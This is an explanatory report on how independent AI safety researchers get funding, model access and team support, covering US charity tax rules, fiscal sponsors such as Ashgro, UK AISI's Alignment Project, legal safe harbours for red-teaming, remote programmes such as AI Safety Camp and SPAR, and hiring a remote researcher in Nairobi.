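Researchers who cannot get a place at a company, a fellowship or a government institute can work independently if someone will fund them. On a grant, Marina could work from São Paulo, studying public models, without needing a visa or a security clearance. But US tax law limits which charitable funds can pay an individual, so many independent researchers receive their money through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts and administers it for them.

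### Which charities can pay an individual

US law divides 501(c)(3) charities into public charities and private foundations. A public charity usually gets its money from many donors or from government, while a private foundation usually gets it from one person, family or company. A donor-advised fund is an account that a donor opens at a public charity. The donor gives up the money and takes the tax deduction immediately, then recommends grants over the following years.

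Public charities have the most freedom. One could give Marina a grant for charitable research if it recorded why it chose her and how she spent the money.

A private foundation owes a 20 percent tax on a research grant to an individual unless the foundation meets the conditions in the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*. The foundation must choose from a reasonably large group of people by objective criteria, and the people choosing must not stand to gain from the choice. The grant must have an accepted purpose, such as producing a report or improving a scientific skill. The IRS must also approve the foundation's selection procedure in advance. A foundation that sent Marina $100,000 just because its director admired her work would owe $20,000 in tax.

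In *Determination Letter 202430011* (2024), the IRS approved a foundation's programme of grants to individuals for neuroscience and related research. Such an approval covers the whole procedure, so the foundation does not need a new one for each grant. In one case, the IRS took more than 45 days to reply, so the foundation could treat its procedure as approved until the IRS objected. A foundation could plausibly get approval for a similar programme in AI safety, but it may not think this worth the effort for one researcher.

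Donor-advised funds cannot pay individuals, according to the Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds*. If one did, the charity that runs it would owe a 20 percent tax under the U.S. Code's *Taxes on taxable distributions*. A manager who knowingly agreed to the payment would owe a 5 percent tax, up to $10,000, according to the Long Island Community Foundation's *Grants and Other Distributions from Donor-Advised Funds*. On a $100,000 grant to Marina, the charity would owe $20,000 and the manager $5,000.

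In November 2023, the Treasury and the IRS proposed regulations that would define more precisely which accounts count as donor-advised funds. As of May 2026, the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966* still listed them as proposed. The regulations matter to a fiscal sponsor that holds one donor's money for one project. If that account counted as a donor-advised fund, the sponsor could not grant the money to an individual.

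If Marina joined a Brazilian nonprofit, a US funder could pay the nonprofit instead. A private foundation would usually either get written advice from a tax specialist that the nonprofit is equivalent to a US public charity, or exercise "expenditure responsibility". This means investigating the nonprofit beforehand, signing an agreement on how it will use the money, collecting reports from it and reporting the grant to the IRS. Donor-advised funds face similar requirements.

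| Source of the money | Grant to Marina | Grant to a Brazilian nonprofit | Grant to a US public charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity | Yes, with records | Yes, with records and control over its use | Yes |
| Private foundation | Only under a procedure the IRS has approved | Only with an equivalence opinion or expenditure responsibility | Yes |
| Donor-advised fund | No | Only with an equivalence opinion or expenditure responsibility | Yes |

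### What a fiscal sponsor does

All these funders can easily pay a US public charity, so a researcher who works through one can accept money from any of them. Setting up a new charity for one person is slow and expensive. Ashgro, a public charity that sponsors AI safety projects, suggests in its *FAQs* that sponsorship suits small or temporary projects, such as a new five-person policy group or an independent technical researcher with a grant.

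When Ashgro sponsors a project, the project legally becomes part of Ashgro and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. A salary is not a grant, so the rules on grants to individuals do not apply. Employment also avoids most of the doubt about employment status that surrounds fellowships. But the researcher gives up some legal independence, because the sponsor is responsible for the work and, like other employers, normally owns the results.

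Other sponsors accept the donation, regrant it to the researcher and check how the researcher spends it. The researcher remains legally separate from the sponsor, which suits people who want to keep ownership of their work or who live in a country where the sponsor cannot easily employ them.

A regranting sponsor must itself decide whom to fund. If a foundation earmarks money for Marina and the sponsor merely forwards it, the IRS can treat the payment as the foundation's own grant to her. The foundation avoids this if the sponsor chooses the recipient completely independently. If the sponsor is a public charity that supervises the project, the regulations also let the foundation suggest Marina, as long as the sponsor controls the choice.

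Ashgro typically charges 5 to 10 percent of a project's revenue, depending on the project's size and complexity, and handles its accounting, legal work and tax compliance. It works with projects in most countries. Because its projects must follow the rules for charities, they cannot support political candidates and can do only limited lobbying. A governance researcher sponsored by Ashgro could study a proposed AI law, but could not spend most of the grant campaigning for it.

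Convergence Analysis, a nonprofit that does its own AI safety and governance research, also sponsors outside teams. It holds their funds, provides contracts, files returns and checks that the money serves a charitable purpose. Its sponsored projects have included Modeling Cooperation, Technologies for Pandemic Defense and a research partnership with a team in Oxford. Convergence could provide these services either by employing the researchers or by regranting funds to them, so an applicant would need to ask which it would do.

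A sponsor can also help a new organisation start before it has its own charitable status. FAR.AI, now an established safety research nonprofit, spent most of 2022 as a project of the Players Philanthropy Fund, a general fiscal sponsor, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. It incorporated that October.

The main risk comes from the sponsor holding the project's money. If a sponsor runs into financial trouble, its projects can fail too, and even an orderly closure forces them to find a new sponsor. Open Collective Foundation, which sponsored hundreds of groups, announced in 2024 that it would dissolve. A researcher should therefore check a sponsor's accounts as well as its fee before signing.

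### A $100,000 grant by three routes

Dana, a hypothetical American researcher, is single and lives in Texas, which has no state income tax. She gets $100,000 to work for a year and has no other income or research expenses. In the table below, the funder pays her directly, through a sponsor that regrants the money, or through a sponsor that employs her. Each sponsor charges 10 percent, the top of Ashgro's usual range.

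*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of funders updated in January 2025, estimates that an employee typically costs about 30 percent more than their salary because of payroll taxes, health insurance and retirement benefits. The sponsor that employs Dana has $90,000 left after its fee, so it can pay a salary of $69,231 ($90,000 ÷ 1.3). The figures use 2026 federal tax rates and treat the two grants as self-employment income.

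| | Direct grant | Regranting sponsor | Employing sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's fee | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $0 | $0 | $5,296 |
| Insurance, pension and other benefits | $0 | $0 | $15,473 |
| **Dana's income before tax** | **$100,000** | **$90,000** | **$69,231** |
| Dana's Social Security and Medicare taxes | $14,130 | $12,717 | $5,296 |
| Federal income tax | $11,616 | $9,571 | $6,401 |
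| **Cash left** | **$74,254** | **$67,712** | **$57,534** |
| **Cash left if Dana bought the same benefits herself** | **About $62,200** | **About $55,600** | **$57,534** |

The direct grant leaves Dana with almost $17,000 more cash than employment, but no insurance or pension. If she bought the same benefits and deducted their cost from her taxable income, the gap would shrink to about $4,700. Employment would also leave her about $1,900 better off than regranting, because benefits from an employer are exempt from Social Security and Medicare taxes.

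These results depend on how the IRS classifies the grant. If it accepted the grant as a fellowship rather than self-employment income, Dana would owe no Social Security or Medicare tax and would keep about $86,800 of the direct grant before buying insurance. If the grant counted as self-employment income, she might qualify for a business income deduction worth up to about $3,400. She should ask an accountant before spending any of these potential savings.

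If the money for Dana's grant is in a donor-advised fund, she can't receive it directly. She needs a charity to receive it, so she can get the grant only by paying the sponsor's $10,000 fee. Marina would generally owe Brazilian rather than US tax on a grant for research in São Paulo.

### The Alignment Project

Government money for independent researchers also tends to go through organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched The Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities. OpenAI later added £5.6 million, and other new funders brought the total to £27 million. The project funds work on preventing AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions, usually with grants of between £50,000 and £1 million.

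UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 projects, or at most 7.5 percent of applications. The funded projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

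The rules on who could apply to UK AISI's Alignment Project were confusing for people without an employer. *How to apply* invited researchers at any "university, start-up, non-profit or independent team worldwide", but *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required the applicant organisation to be an academic institution, a nonprofit or a for-profit company. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) added that the lead applicant needed an employment contract with that organisation for the full length of the grant, which excluded most doctoral students from leading a project.

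According to the same document, the programme welcomed independent researchers and would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the grant. Neither Marina's nationality nor her living in São Paulo would have mattered. But if the programme applied its employment rule strictly, she would have needed a sponsor that employs researchers, as Ashgro does, rather than one that only regrants the money.

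The programme also warned people changing careers that it was less likely to approve them without evidence of successful work in the field, and it did not pay for training. It normally paid monthly in arrears, after progress reports, though it could make one advance payment in exceptional cases. A university can cover salaries while it waits for the money, but someone living on savings may not be able to wait.

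The institute's announcement highlights three projects, which belong to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and to teams led by professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. The institute did not report how many grants went to people without an employer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, also has a fund for outside research. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round with over 100 proposals, and the recipients include the universities of Illinois and Toronto.

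OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced the company's contribution, uses "independent" to mean independent of the large AI companies, so a professor at Yale counts. The budget for independent research can therefore grow without more money going to people like Marina.

UK AISI had promised to open a second round of Alignment Project funding in summer 2026. *The Alignment Project* now describes applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. An independent researcher who spent the spring preparing a proposal for the second round would have been unable to submit it.

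### Visas, mentors and access to models

A grant does not come with a US visa. A fiscal sponsor that employs the researcher could in principle petition for an H-1B, and might be exempt from the annual cap if it qualified as a research nonprofit. But Ashgro does not list visas among its services, and a sponsor that mainly does administration could struggle to qualify. It would be easier for Marina to use a grant in São Paulo than to move to Berkeley with it.

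Independent researchers usually have to find their own mentors. A fiscal sponsor checks the budget, not whether an experiment makes sense. Without the regular meetings that a programme like MATS provides, a grantee has to email people who have no obligation to help. The Alignment Project is an exception, because it can assign an expert from the UK AI Security Institute to support a project throughout.

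Access to models is a bigger obstacle for some kinds of research than for others. A mathematician may need none, and an interpretability researcher can use models that anyone can download. But OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that requires the most advanced models and large amounts of computing.

Companies give some outsiders deeper access, but they usually choose organisations. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had provided company hardware, office space and internal tools to a team from METR. Six METR staff had joined the arrangement, according to Neely's (2026) commentary on the announcement, *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*. METR can publish its risk assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the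 redactions were justified.

*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Anthropic still decides what falls within the redaction categories. Even so, METR got terms that a lone researcher would be unlikely to get. FAR.AI also has some bargaining power. It has turned down contracts that limited its right to publish and caps income from for-profit AI developers at 10 percent of its revenue. A researcher with one contract and no savings could hardly afford either policy.

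### Testing a model against its terms

Independent researchers can test released models like any other customer, but looking for dangerous behaviour may break the developer's rules. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, for example, a researcher has to ask it for that help. The developer can respond by closing the account or suing for breach of contract.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They reported no case of an AI company suing a safety researcher. For most researchers, losing the account is probably a more realistic danger than a lawsuit, and it can also end other projects that use the same model.

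Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions with each other and with other people who test models, so they could not measure how much research the rules had prevented. They described researchers who chose milder tests to avoid trouble, or shared findings only with close contacts. They also had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by FAR.AI about the proposal, the speaker added that some researchers feared damaging their chances of a job at the companies they tested. Independent researchers who hope to work at these companies have a particular reason to be careful.

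Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow the companies' rules for reporting flaws. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue them for this work, and a technical safe harbour would be a promise not to suspend their accounts for it. The second promise matters because protection from lawsuits would be of limited use to a researcher who had lost access to the model.

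Companies can fairly object that a safety researcher and a criminal may type the same prompt, so a promise not to act against researchers could give the criminal an excuse. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who should have a protected account, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The first option would make abuse harder, but independent researchers would again need an institution to vouch for them. An appeal process would suit them better, as long as the company answered quickly.

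### What companies have adopted

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* reports that, in 2024, none of the seven leading developers covered by the proposal offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the proposal to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress already encouraged companies to protect people who look for security flaws, but not people who study AI safety.

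The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and it may not cover AI research that has little to do with security, such as testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. Ilona Cohen made a similar point in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. She is the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes that let companies invite outsiders to find flaws in their systems.

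In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith testing, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if someone else makes a legal claim. This covers much of the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The safe harbour may also prevent account suspensions, depending on how the company applies the exemptions.

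The framework is voluntary, available only to HackerOne's customers, and limited to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. HackerOne did not name any adopters when it announced the framework. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers can use its other services without adopting the safe harbour.

OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept closer control of outside testing, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI selects members for its own network of testers, commissions their work and may use some of them for only five to ten hours a year. Under Anthropic's policy for reporting security flaws, researchers are expected to do no more than necessary to prove a flaw exists and to notify the company before disclosing it. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. The policy is useful to someone who finds a security flaw, but less suited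 to a study that needs thousands of harmful prompts to measure how often a model complies.

Before starting such a study, Marina should look for a written policy that covers her kind of test and, if there isn't one, ask the company for permission. She could also begin with a downloadable model. No company can suspend her access to a copy on her own computer, though the model's licence may restrict how she uses it.

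### How independent researchers fare

There is little good evidence on how productive independent researchers are or how long they stay independent. Their grants tend to be small. In the funding overview, the median AI safety grant was $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund, which often funds individuals, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which mostly funds organisations. On Dana's budget, $25,000 would last three months. Some of these grants pay for study or a career change, so a grant that leads to no paper isn't necessarily a failed attempt at a research career.

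In the 2024 MATS alumni survey, 29 percent of respondents were working independently, which gives a rough idea of how common independent work is among people who have trained for the field. Some may have chosen it, while others were between jobs, and the survey does not show how many were still independent a year later.

*There should be more AI safety orgs*, an essay by a founder of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that working independently is a temporary solution for a small number of people. People with families or established careers are rarely willing to take the risk, and many work better in a team with a regular salary. The author also believed women were more reluctant than men to work independently, but acknowledged that the evidence was anecdotal. The author had just started an organisation and admitted to being biased in favour of new ones.

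The argument about financial risk is convincing even without a survey. Dana could live on her grant for a year, but she would have to start looking for the next one well before it ended. A parent with a mortgage would find that harder than a recent graduate would. The essay's estimate that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places is much less certain, because it came from the author's impressions of hiring rounds. If it is even roughly right, though, many people choose between independent research and no safety research at all, so comparing independents with employees makes independence look worse than it is.

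The best argument for independence is that an organisation's priorities limit what its staff work on. OpenAI, arguing against its own interest as an employer, says that outside researchers can test different assumptions and pursue theoretical ideas that do not fit any one organisation's plans, which would matter most if today's methods stopped working. Small groups with loose ties to the rest of the field may also find it easier to develop an unpopular idea, and if it is wrong, they mostly waste their own time.

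The Alignment Project's grants to economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists fit this argument, but many of the recipients have university support, so the grants are better evidence for doing research outside AI companies than for doing it alone. A lone researcher also has no colleagues nearby to point out when an idea is neglected because it does not work.

Independent research therefore seems most promising for someone who already has research experience, a specific idea that needs little computing, and enough savings to survive a gap between grants. Most newcomers would probably learn faster in a team. The Apollo founder's essay suggests a compromise in which two to five people are independently funded for about half a year, see whether they work well together, and then either build an organisation or disband. A fiscal sponsor makes this easier because the group does not have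 to set up a charity before it knows whether it needs one.

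## Remote programmes: AI Safety Camp and SPAR

An independent researcher can avoid the visa system but usually works alone. AI Safety Camp and SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) offer a team and a research lead without requiring travel. Both run online and part-time for about three months. Most participants receive little or no money, so the organisers also avoid many of the rules on tax and employment. Those rules apply when an organisation pays a remote researcher a full-time salary.

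### How the programmes work

AI Safety Camp held its first camp in 2018 and later moved online. People with an idea and some research experience apply to lead a project, and the organisers help them turn it into a plan. The experience requirement is fairly low, and one year of a PhD or a previous safety programme meets it. According to the camp's call for project leads, the leads then review applications and choose their own teams. The camp's *11th edition*, held from January to April 2026, listed 27 public projects. Teams are normally small, but AI Safety Camp named 23 people on one interpretability project in 2025.

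SPAR began as a project of a student group, the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students, whose *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC Berkeley* (2023) described a first round with 12 researchers and 38 participants. The nonprofit Kairos now runs the programme. Mentors come from organisations such as Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*, SPAR asks mentors to have roughly the experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow. Of the more than 130 projects SPAR offered in spring 2026, about 58 were on alignment, evaluations and control, and about 45 on policy and governance.

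| | AI Safety Camp | SPAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 10 a week | 5 to 20 a week for mentees, 2 to 10 for mentors |
| Team | Usually three to five people, including the lead | About four mentees per project |
| Pay | Small stipends when funds allow | None as standard |
| Cost per participant | About $800, or $2,000 with stipends | Not published |
| Where participants live | Mostly outside the main hubs, with no published breakdown | 55 countries in autumn 2025 |

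In a budget for about 160 people, AI Safety Camp allotted $128,000 to organisers' salaries and software and $185,000 to stipends, at $1,500 for each lead and $1,000 for each team member. A team member who worked 10 hours a week for three months would earn about $8 an hour. In its fundraising appeal for the 11th edition, the camp said it could pay stipends only if it raised $300,000, and would offer them only to people who said the money would help their work. After an earlier appeal, an organiser wrote on Manifund that leftover money would cover some stipends for participants from low-income countries.

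The *Mentor* page on SPAR's website calls SPAR a volunteer programme. Kairos was considering stipends for mentors or mentees, among other changes, when it advertised for a new head of the programme in 2026.

SPAR has more applicants than places. In autumn 2025 it had 80 projects and 309 mentees, according to Kairos. One project received 249 applications and another received five. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that 13 percent of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33 percent of those who applied to six to ten. Applications have since grown much faster than places. Kairos (2026) reported 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 mentees.

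### What participants do afterwards

The most detailed assessment of either programme is one that Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research published in January 2024. They surveyed participants from every camp and received 24 replies, about 10 percent of the total. To avoid relying on people who chose to reply, they also looked up the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which were online.

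Of those 101 people, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something since, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field and might have moved into safety anyway. Holton and Yagudin excluded those people, which left eight (7.9 percent of the 101) whose careers had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. One was Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research.

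In the survey, four of the 24 respondents (17 percent) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the participants who did not reply, the figure would be 1.6 percent of all participants. Holton and Yagudin estimated the figure at 5 to 10 percent.

That estimate is plausible, but it depends on a judgement about what eight people would otherwise have done. The study had no comparison group of rejected applicants. People who sign up for an online safety camp are already interested in the subject, and some might have entered the field another way within a year. But counting publications misses people who went into engineering or policy jobs and published nothing. The study also did not assess research quality.

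Arb had ties to the camp it was evaluating. The camp paid it $10,000 for the assessment, two of Arb's directors were camp alumni, and the camp's organisers could comment on a draft. Arb also described Gavin Leech, one of its own co-founders, as typical of the researchers who credited the camp with their move into safety. Holton, who did the investigation, was not one of the alumni and had expected to find almost no one whose path had changed. Arb disclosed these ties in its report but not the fee, which the camp's organisers gave in a comment on the report. The method is clear enough for someone else to repeat.

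Holton and Yagudin estimated that the camp spent $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, although their most optimistic and pessimistic assumptions gave $6,000 and $60,000. They compared this with $53,000, the average cost of a year's grant for someone learning safety research. The comparison favours the camp because it leaves out participants' unpaid time. If 100 people each work 120 hours and five to ten become researchers, the camp also uses 1,200 to 2,400 hours of work per new researcher, most of it by people who do not stay in the field. Those hours are not wasted if the projects are useful, but participants still give up time they could have used for something else.

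AI Safety Camp lists 11 projects that later received about $1.4 million in grants in total. Two of them, one on policy for high-risk AI and the other on whether advanced AI can be made safe at all, received about 65 percent of the money. These were the camp's most successful projects, so a typical team is unlikely to receive a grant.

SPAR has published less. Kairos identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after joining one of its programmes. It used an AI agent to search for former participants and checked each result by hand, which is better than relying on survey replies. Kairos considers the count conservative. But the count covers all of Kairos's programmes, including its support for university groups, so it does not give a placement rate for SPAR. Kairos's *Head of SPAR* gives a total of more than 1,000 people trained across the main programmes,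 which would make the overall rate about 8 percent at most. The similarity to Arb's figure is a coincidence, since Arb estimated how many people the camp had changed and Kairos counted jobs.

The claims about papers are harder to reconcile. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* tells applicants that most projects lead to published papers or preprints. Kairos' *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale* reports more than 800 people supported and more than 50 publications. At four mentees per project, 800 people would make about 200 projects, with only around one in four producing a publication. Papers from recent projects may be unfinished, or preprints may be counted differently on the two pages.

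Kairos is well placed to test SPAR with an admissions lottery because SPAR mentors often have more strong candidates than places. No such comparison exists for MATS.

### What remote work leaves in place

A researcher who works remotely avoids US visas and entry bans but still needs the right to work where they live. A Kenyan citizen in Nairobi has that right automatically, but a Sudanese researcher who has fled there may need a permit.

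An organisation that hires someone abroad generally has to follow that country's employment law and may have to register there, withhold income tax and pay social contributions. It may also create a "permanent establishment", a lasting presence that lets the country tax its profits, and a home office can count as one. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, updated the guidance on its model tax treaty in November 2025. Under the updated guidance, a home where someone does less than half their work generally does not count. Above that level, the main question is whether the organisation has a commercial reason for someone to be in that country, such as meeting customers. Wanting to hire a particular person who happens to live there is not enough. A research nonprofit with no customers abroad therefore runs much less risk of creating a permanent establishment than an AI company with a sales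 business.

Many organisations avoid setting up a foreign payroll by using an employer of record, a company that legally employs the researcher in the researcher's own country. It runs the payroll, withholds tax and provides the benefits that local law requires, then bills the organisation for these costs plus a fee. The organisation still directs the daily work. This solves most of the payroll problem, but a tax authority or court could still decide that the organisation itself has tax or employment obligations in that country.

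None of this gets around sanctions or export controls. A US nonprofit that cannot legally pay a researcher in Iran cannot do so through an employer of record either. Even an unpaid place might violate sanctions, because mentoring could count as a service, as NeurIPS feared peer review did.

Some remote researchers also cannot use the models they want to study. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, Russia or Iran, and using a VPN to hide one's location would break the companies' terms. A student in Shanghai could join a project on a model anyone can download, but on a project about Claude, a teammate elsewhere would have to run the experiments and send the results.

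### Hiring a researcher in Nairobi

Suppose the Berkeley nonprofit that wanted Marina has $60,000 a year to pay Achieng, a Kenyan citizen in Nairobi, to work full-time on evaluations under one of its researchers. Kenya is not under a general US embargo, and both OpenAI and Anthropic offer their models there. The nonprofit is a public charity, so it could sign a contract with her, hire her through an employer of record or give her a grant.

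The table assumes that the employer of record charges $600 a month, a common advertised price. It also assumes that an employer in Kenya pays a 1.5 percent housing levy and about $600 a year towards the state pension.

| | Contract | Employer of record | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | None | $7,200 | None |
| Employer contributions | None | About $1,370 | None |
| **Achieng's income before tax** | **$60,000** | **About $51,430** | **$60,000** |
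| Who handles her Kenyan tax | Achieng | The employer of record | Achieng |
| Paid leave | Only if the contract provides it | At least 21 working days a year | None |
| Who should direct the work | Achieng | The nonprofit | Achieng |

The contract is the cheapest way to give her this job, but it does not fit the work, because she would work full-time under one organisation's supervision, with no other clients. A Kenyan court could decide that she was an employee regardless of the contract. The nonprofit could then owe her paid leave and other benefits, and owe the state unpaid contributions.

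A grant has the same weakness if the nonprofit sets her hours and tasks. The grant would suit her better if she had proposed her own study and could change its direction without asking. Kenya may tax the grant.

The employer of record costs about $8,600 of the $60,000 but fits the job as described. It still leaves some risk. When content moderators in Nairobi sued over their treatment, Kenyan courts let the case proceed against Meta, although an outsourcing company, Sama, had employed them. That case involved many workers and mass redundancies, so it is only loosely comparable to employing one researcher on a good contract, but it is a reason to check that the employer of record is sound and treats her properly.

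It is less certain whether the nonprofit would have a tax presence in Kenya. Kenya and the United States have no income tax treaty, so no treaty limits how Kenyan law applies. Under that law, a foreign organisation can have a permanent establishment if it provides services in Kenya through its staff or other personnel for more than 91 days in a year. The nonprofit could argue that Achieng provides no services to anyone in Kenya. If that argument failed, the nonprofit would probably have little profit to tax, but it might have to register and file returns. An hour with a Kenyan tax adviser before she starts would cost much less than resolving the problem later.

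The employer of record is the best choice for the job the nonprofit has in mind, but a small organisation running a three-month trial might reasonably prefer a contract with a narrow task and a fixed result.

### How distance affects research

Even if the nonprofit can hire Achieng legally, she may do less original work from Nairobi than she would in Berkeley. In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) analysed about 20 million research papers and 4 million patents from the past half-century. They measured how far apart each team's members worked and whether the result was "disruptive", meaning that later authors cited it without also citing the older work it built on. Teams spread across cities were less likely than teams in one place to produce disruptive work. Their members tended to collaborate on technical tasks, such as running experiments and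 analysing data, rather than on developing ideas.

This finding is observational, and people may choose distant partners for projects that are unlikely to be disruptive anyway. The pattern may also have changed. *Disrupting Science*, an earlier working paper by Frey and Giorgio Presidente, found that the disadvantage of remote teams had reversed since about 2010, as the tools for working together improved.

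The finding has limited relevance to the work produced in SPAR and AI Safety Camp. The mentor or lead usually has the main idea before the team exists, and few three-month projects by newcomers would produce breakthroughs in any setting. The finding matters more for what participants learn. If remote members mostly run experiments, they may finish the programme able to carry out someone else's idea but with little practice at finding their own.

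Brucks and Levav (2022) tested idea generation directly in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation*. They randomly assigned 602 people to work in pairs, either in the same room or by video, and gave them five minutes to think of creative uses for a product. The video pairs came up with about 15 percent fewer creative ideas but were no worse at choosing the best one. Brucks and Levav found a similar gap in idea generation among about 1,500 engineers at a telecommunications company. They attributed the gap to people on video fixing their eyes on the screen, which seemed to narrow their thinking.

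A SPAR mentor who wants the team to invent a new test for deception might therefore get fewer ideas by brainstorming on video than in person. But brainstorming is a small part of most projects, and the team can partly compensate by coming up with ideas separately and using the call to choose among them. Brucks and Levav also studied short tasks, whereas a research team has weeks to return to a problem.

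Trials of hybrid work are more encouraging but less relevant. In *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (2024), Bloom, Han and Liang reported a six-month trial with 1,612 employees of the Chinese travel company Trip.com. Those who could work from home two days a week were a third less likely to quit, and their performance reviews over the next two years were no worse. In a smaller trial in Bangladesh, Choudhury and colleagues found that people who split their time between home and the office produced more novel work than those who spent nearly all of it in either place. Everyone in these trials could still meet colleagues regularly, whereas Achieng and her mentor might never meet.

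*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) provides the closest evidence on mentoring. It studied software engineers at a large US company where some teams worked in one building and others were split between two buildings a few blocks apart. Engineers who sat near all their teammates received about a fifth more online feedback on their code, and most of that advantage disappeared when the offices closed in 2020. However, senior engineers wrote less code when they sat with their teams.

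Much safety research consists largely of writing code and checking experiments, so software teams are a reasonable model for it. The study suggests that remote newcomers will get less help unless someone arranges it. SPAR and AI Safety Camp schedule regular contact, but a weekly call does not replace being able to ask a quick question at the next desk. Kairos plans to hire research managers for SPAR to support newer mentors and follow up with mentees, which could provide some of the missing help.

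### Berkeley, remote or nothing

Constellation does not allow remote participation in its Visiting Fellowship. Fellows can set their own hours but should be in the Berkeley office at least three days a week on average. Constellation says that working in person with more than 100 researchers and experts is one of the fellowship's main benefits.

The rule makes sense for that programme. Visiting fellows bring their own projects and could do the same research at home, but they would miss most of the lunchtime conversations with colleagues that Constellation offers. Even Kairos, which runs the largest remote programme, now considers short in-person workshops the best way it knows to move people already familiar with AI safety into the field full-time. One alumnus, commenting on Arb's assessment, said the main benefit of AI Safety Camp was encouragement to take himself seriously as a researcher,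 and guessed that this worked 20 times better in person.

But a researcher who cannot get a US visa cannot work in Berkeley, and without a remote place they might work alone, find a local university group or leave the field. None of the studies of distance compares remote teams with people who have no team at all. The eight career changes in Arb's study are more relevant because they all followed an online camp, but the study does not show how many of those people had been unable to travel.

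Remote places are therefore worth offering even if they are clearly worse than places in Berkeley, as long as they do not take up mentors' time that would do more good elsewhere. A mentor who spends five hours a week on a SPAR project cannot use those hours to mentor a fellow in person. But many SPAR mentors would not have the experience to lead a group at MATS, so not all of SPAR's mentoring time is taken from in-person programmes.

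People shut out of Berkeley lose research time and a stipend as well as proximity. MATS offers few remote places, so the usual substitute is part-time and unpaid. A SPAR mentee does between about 65 and 260 hours of research in a round, while a MATS fellow does 480 and receives a stipend. If fewer SPAR mentees go on to safety jobs, distance may be only a small part of the reason. Achieng could do 20 hours a week for SPAR only if she had savings or another job that left her the time. A stipend would help her more than a better video link, but Kairos would then have to work out how to pay people in 55 countries.

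## What the cases show about who is excluded and which research gets done

Across the eight cases, different laws repeatedly disadvantage researchers who are early in their careers, live outside the United States and have no organisation supporting them. It is harder to show that the field also loses ideas as a result. On the published evidence, mentors and funders probably have more influence than the law on which approaches get attention, although a few legal rules also favour some kinds of research.

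### The eight cases compared

The table sorts the cases by the four legal questions that Marina's offer raised, about entry, pay, technology and funds.

| Case | Question | Who fails | Kind of obstacle | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Entry | People under US entry bans, refused a visa or still waiting for an interview | Prohibition or delay | London, with their own permission to be there, or a remote place |
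| Anthropic fellowship | Entry and pay | People without work authorisation in the US, Britain or Canada | Mostly caution | A fellowship that helps with visas |
| H-1B fee and visa refusals | Entry | Junior researchers whose employer must enter the lottery, and people refused a visa | Delay, prohibition, and cost if the blocked fee returns | A research nonprofit, an O-1 visa or an office abroad |
| June 2026 export directive | Technology | All foreigners, and in practice every customer | Prohibition without a licence | Another company's model or a downloadable one |
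| NeurIPS rule and Chinese exit controls | None of the four | Chinese researchers at listed institutions or in sensitive jobs | Caution by NeurIPS, prohibition by China | Online co-authorship |
| UK AI Security Institute | Pay | People with the wrong nationality or too few years in Britain | Prohibition or delay | A technical post with a lower level of clearance |
| Independent research | Funds | People without an organisation to receive the money | Prohibition for donor-advised funds, cost for private foundations | A fiscal sponsor |
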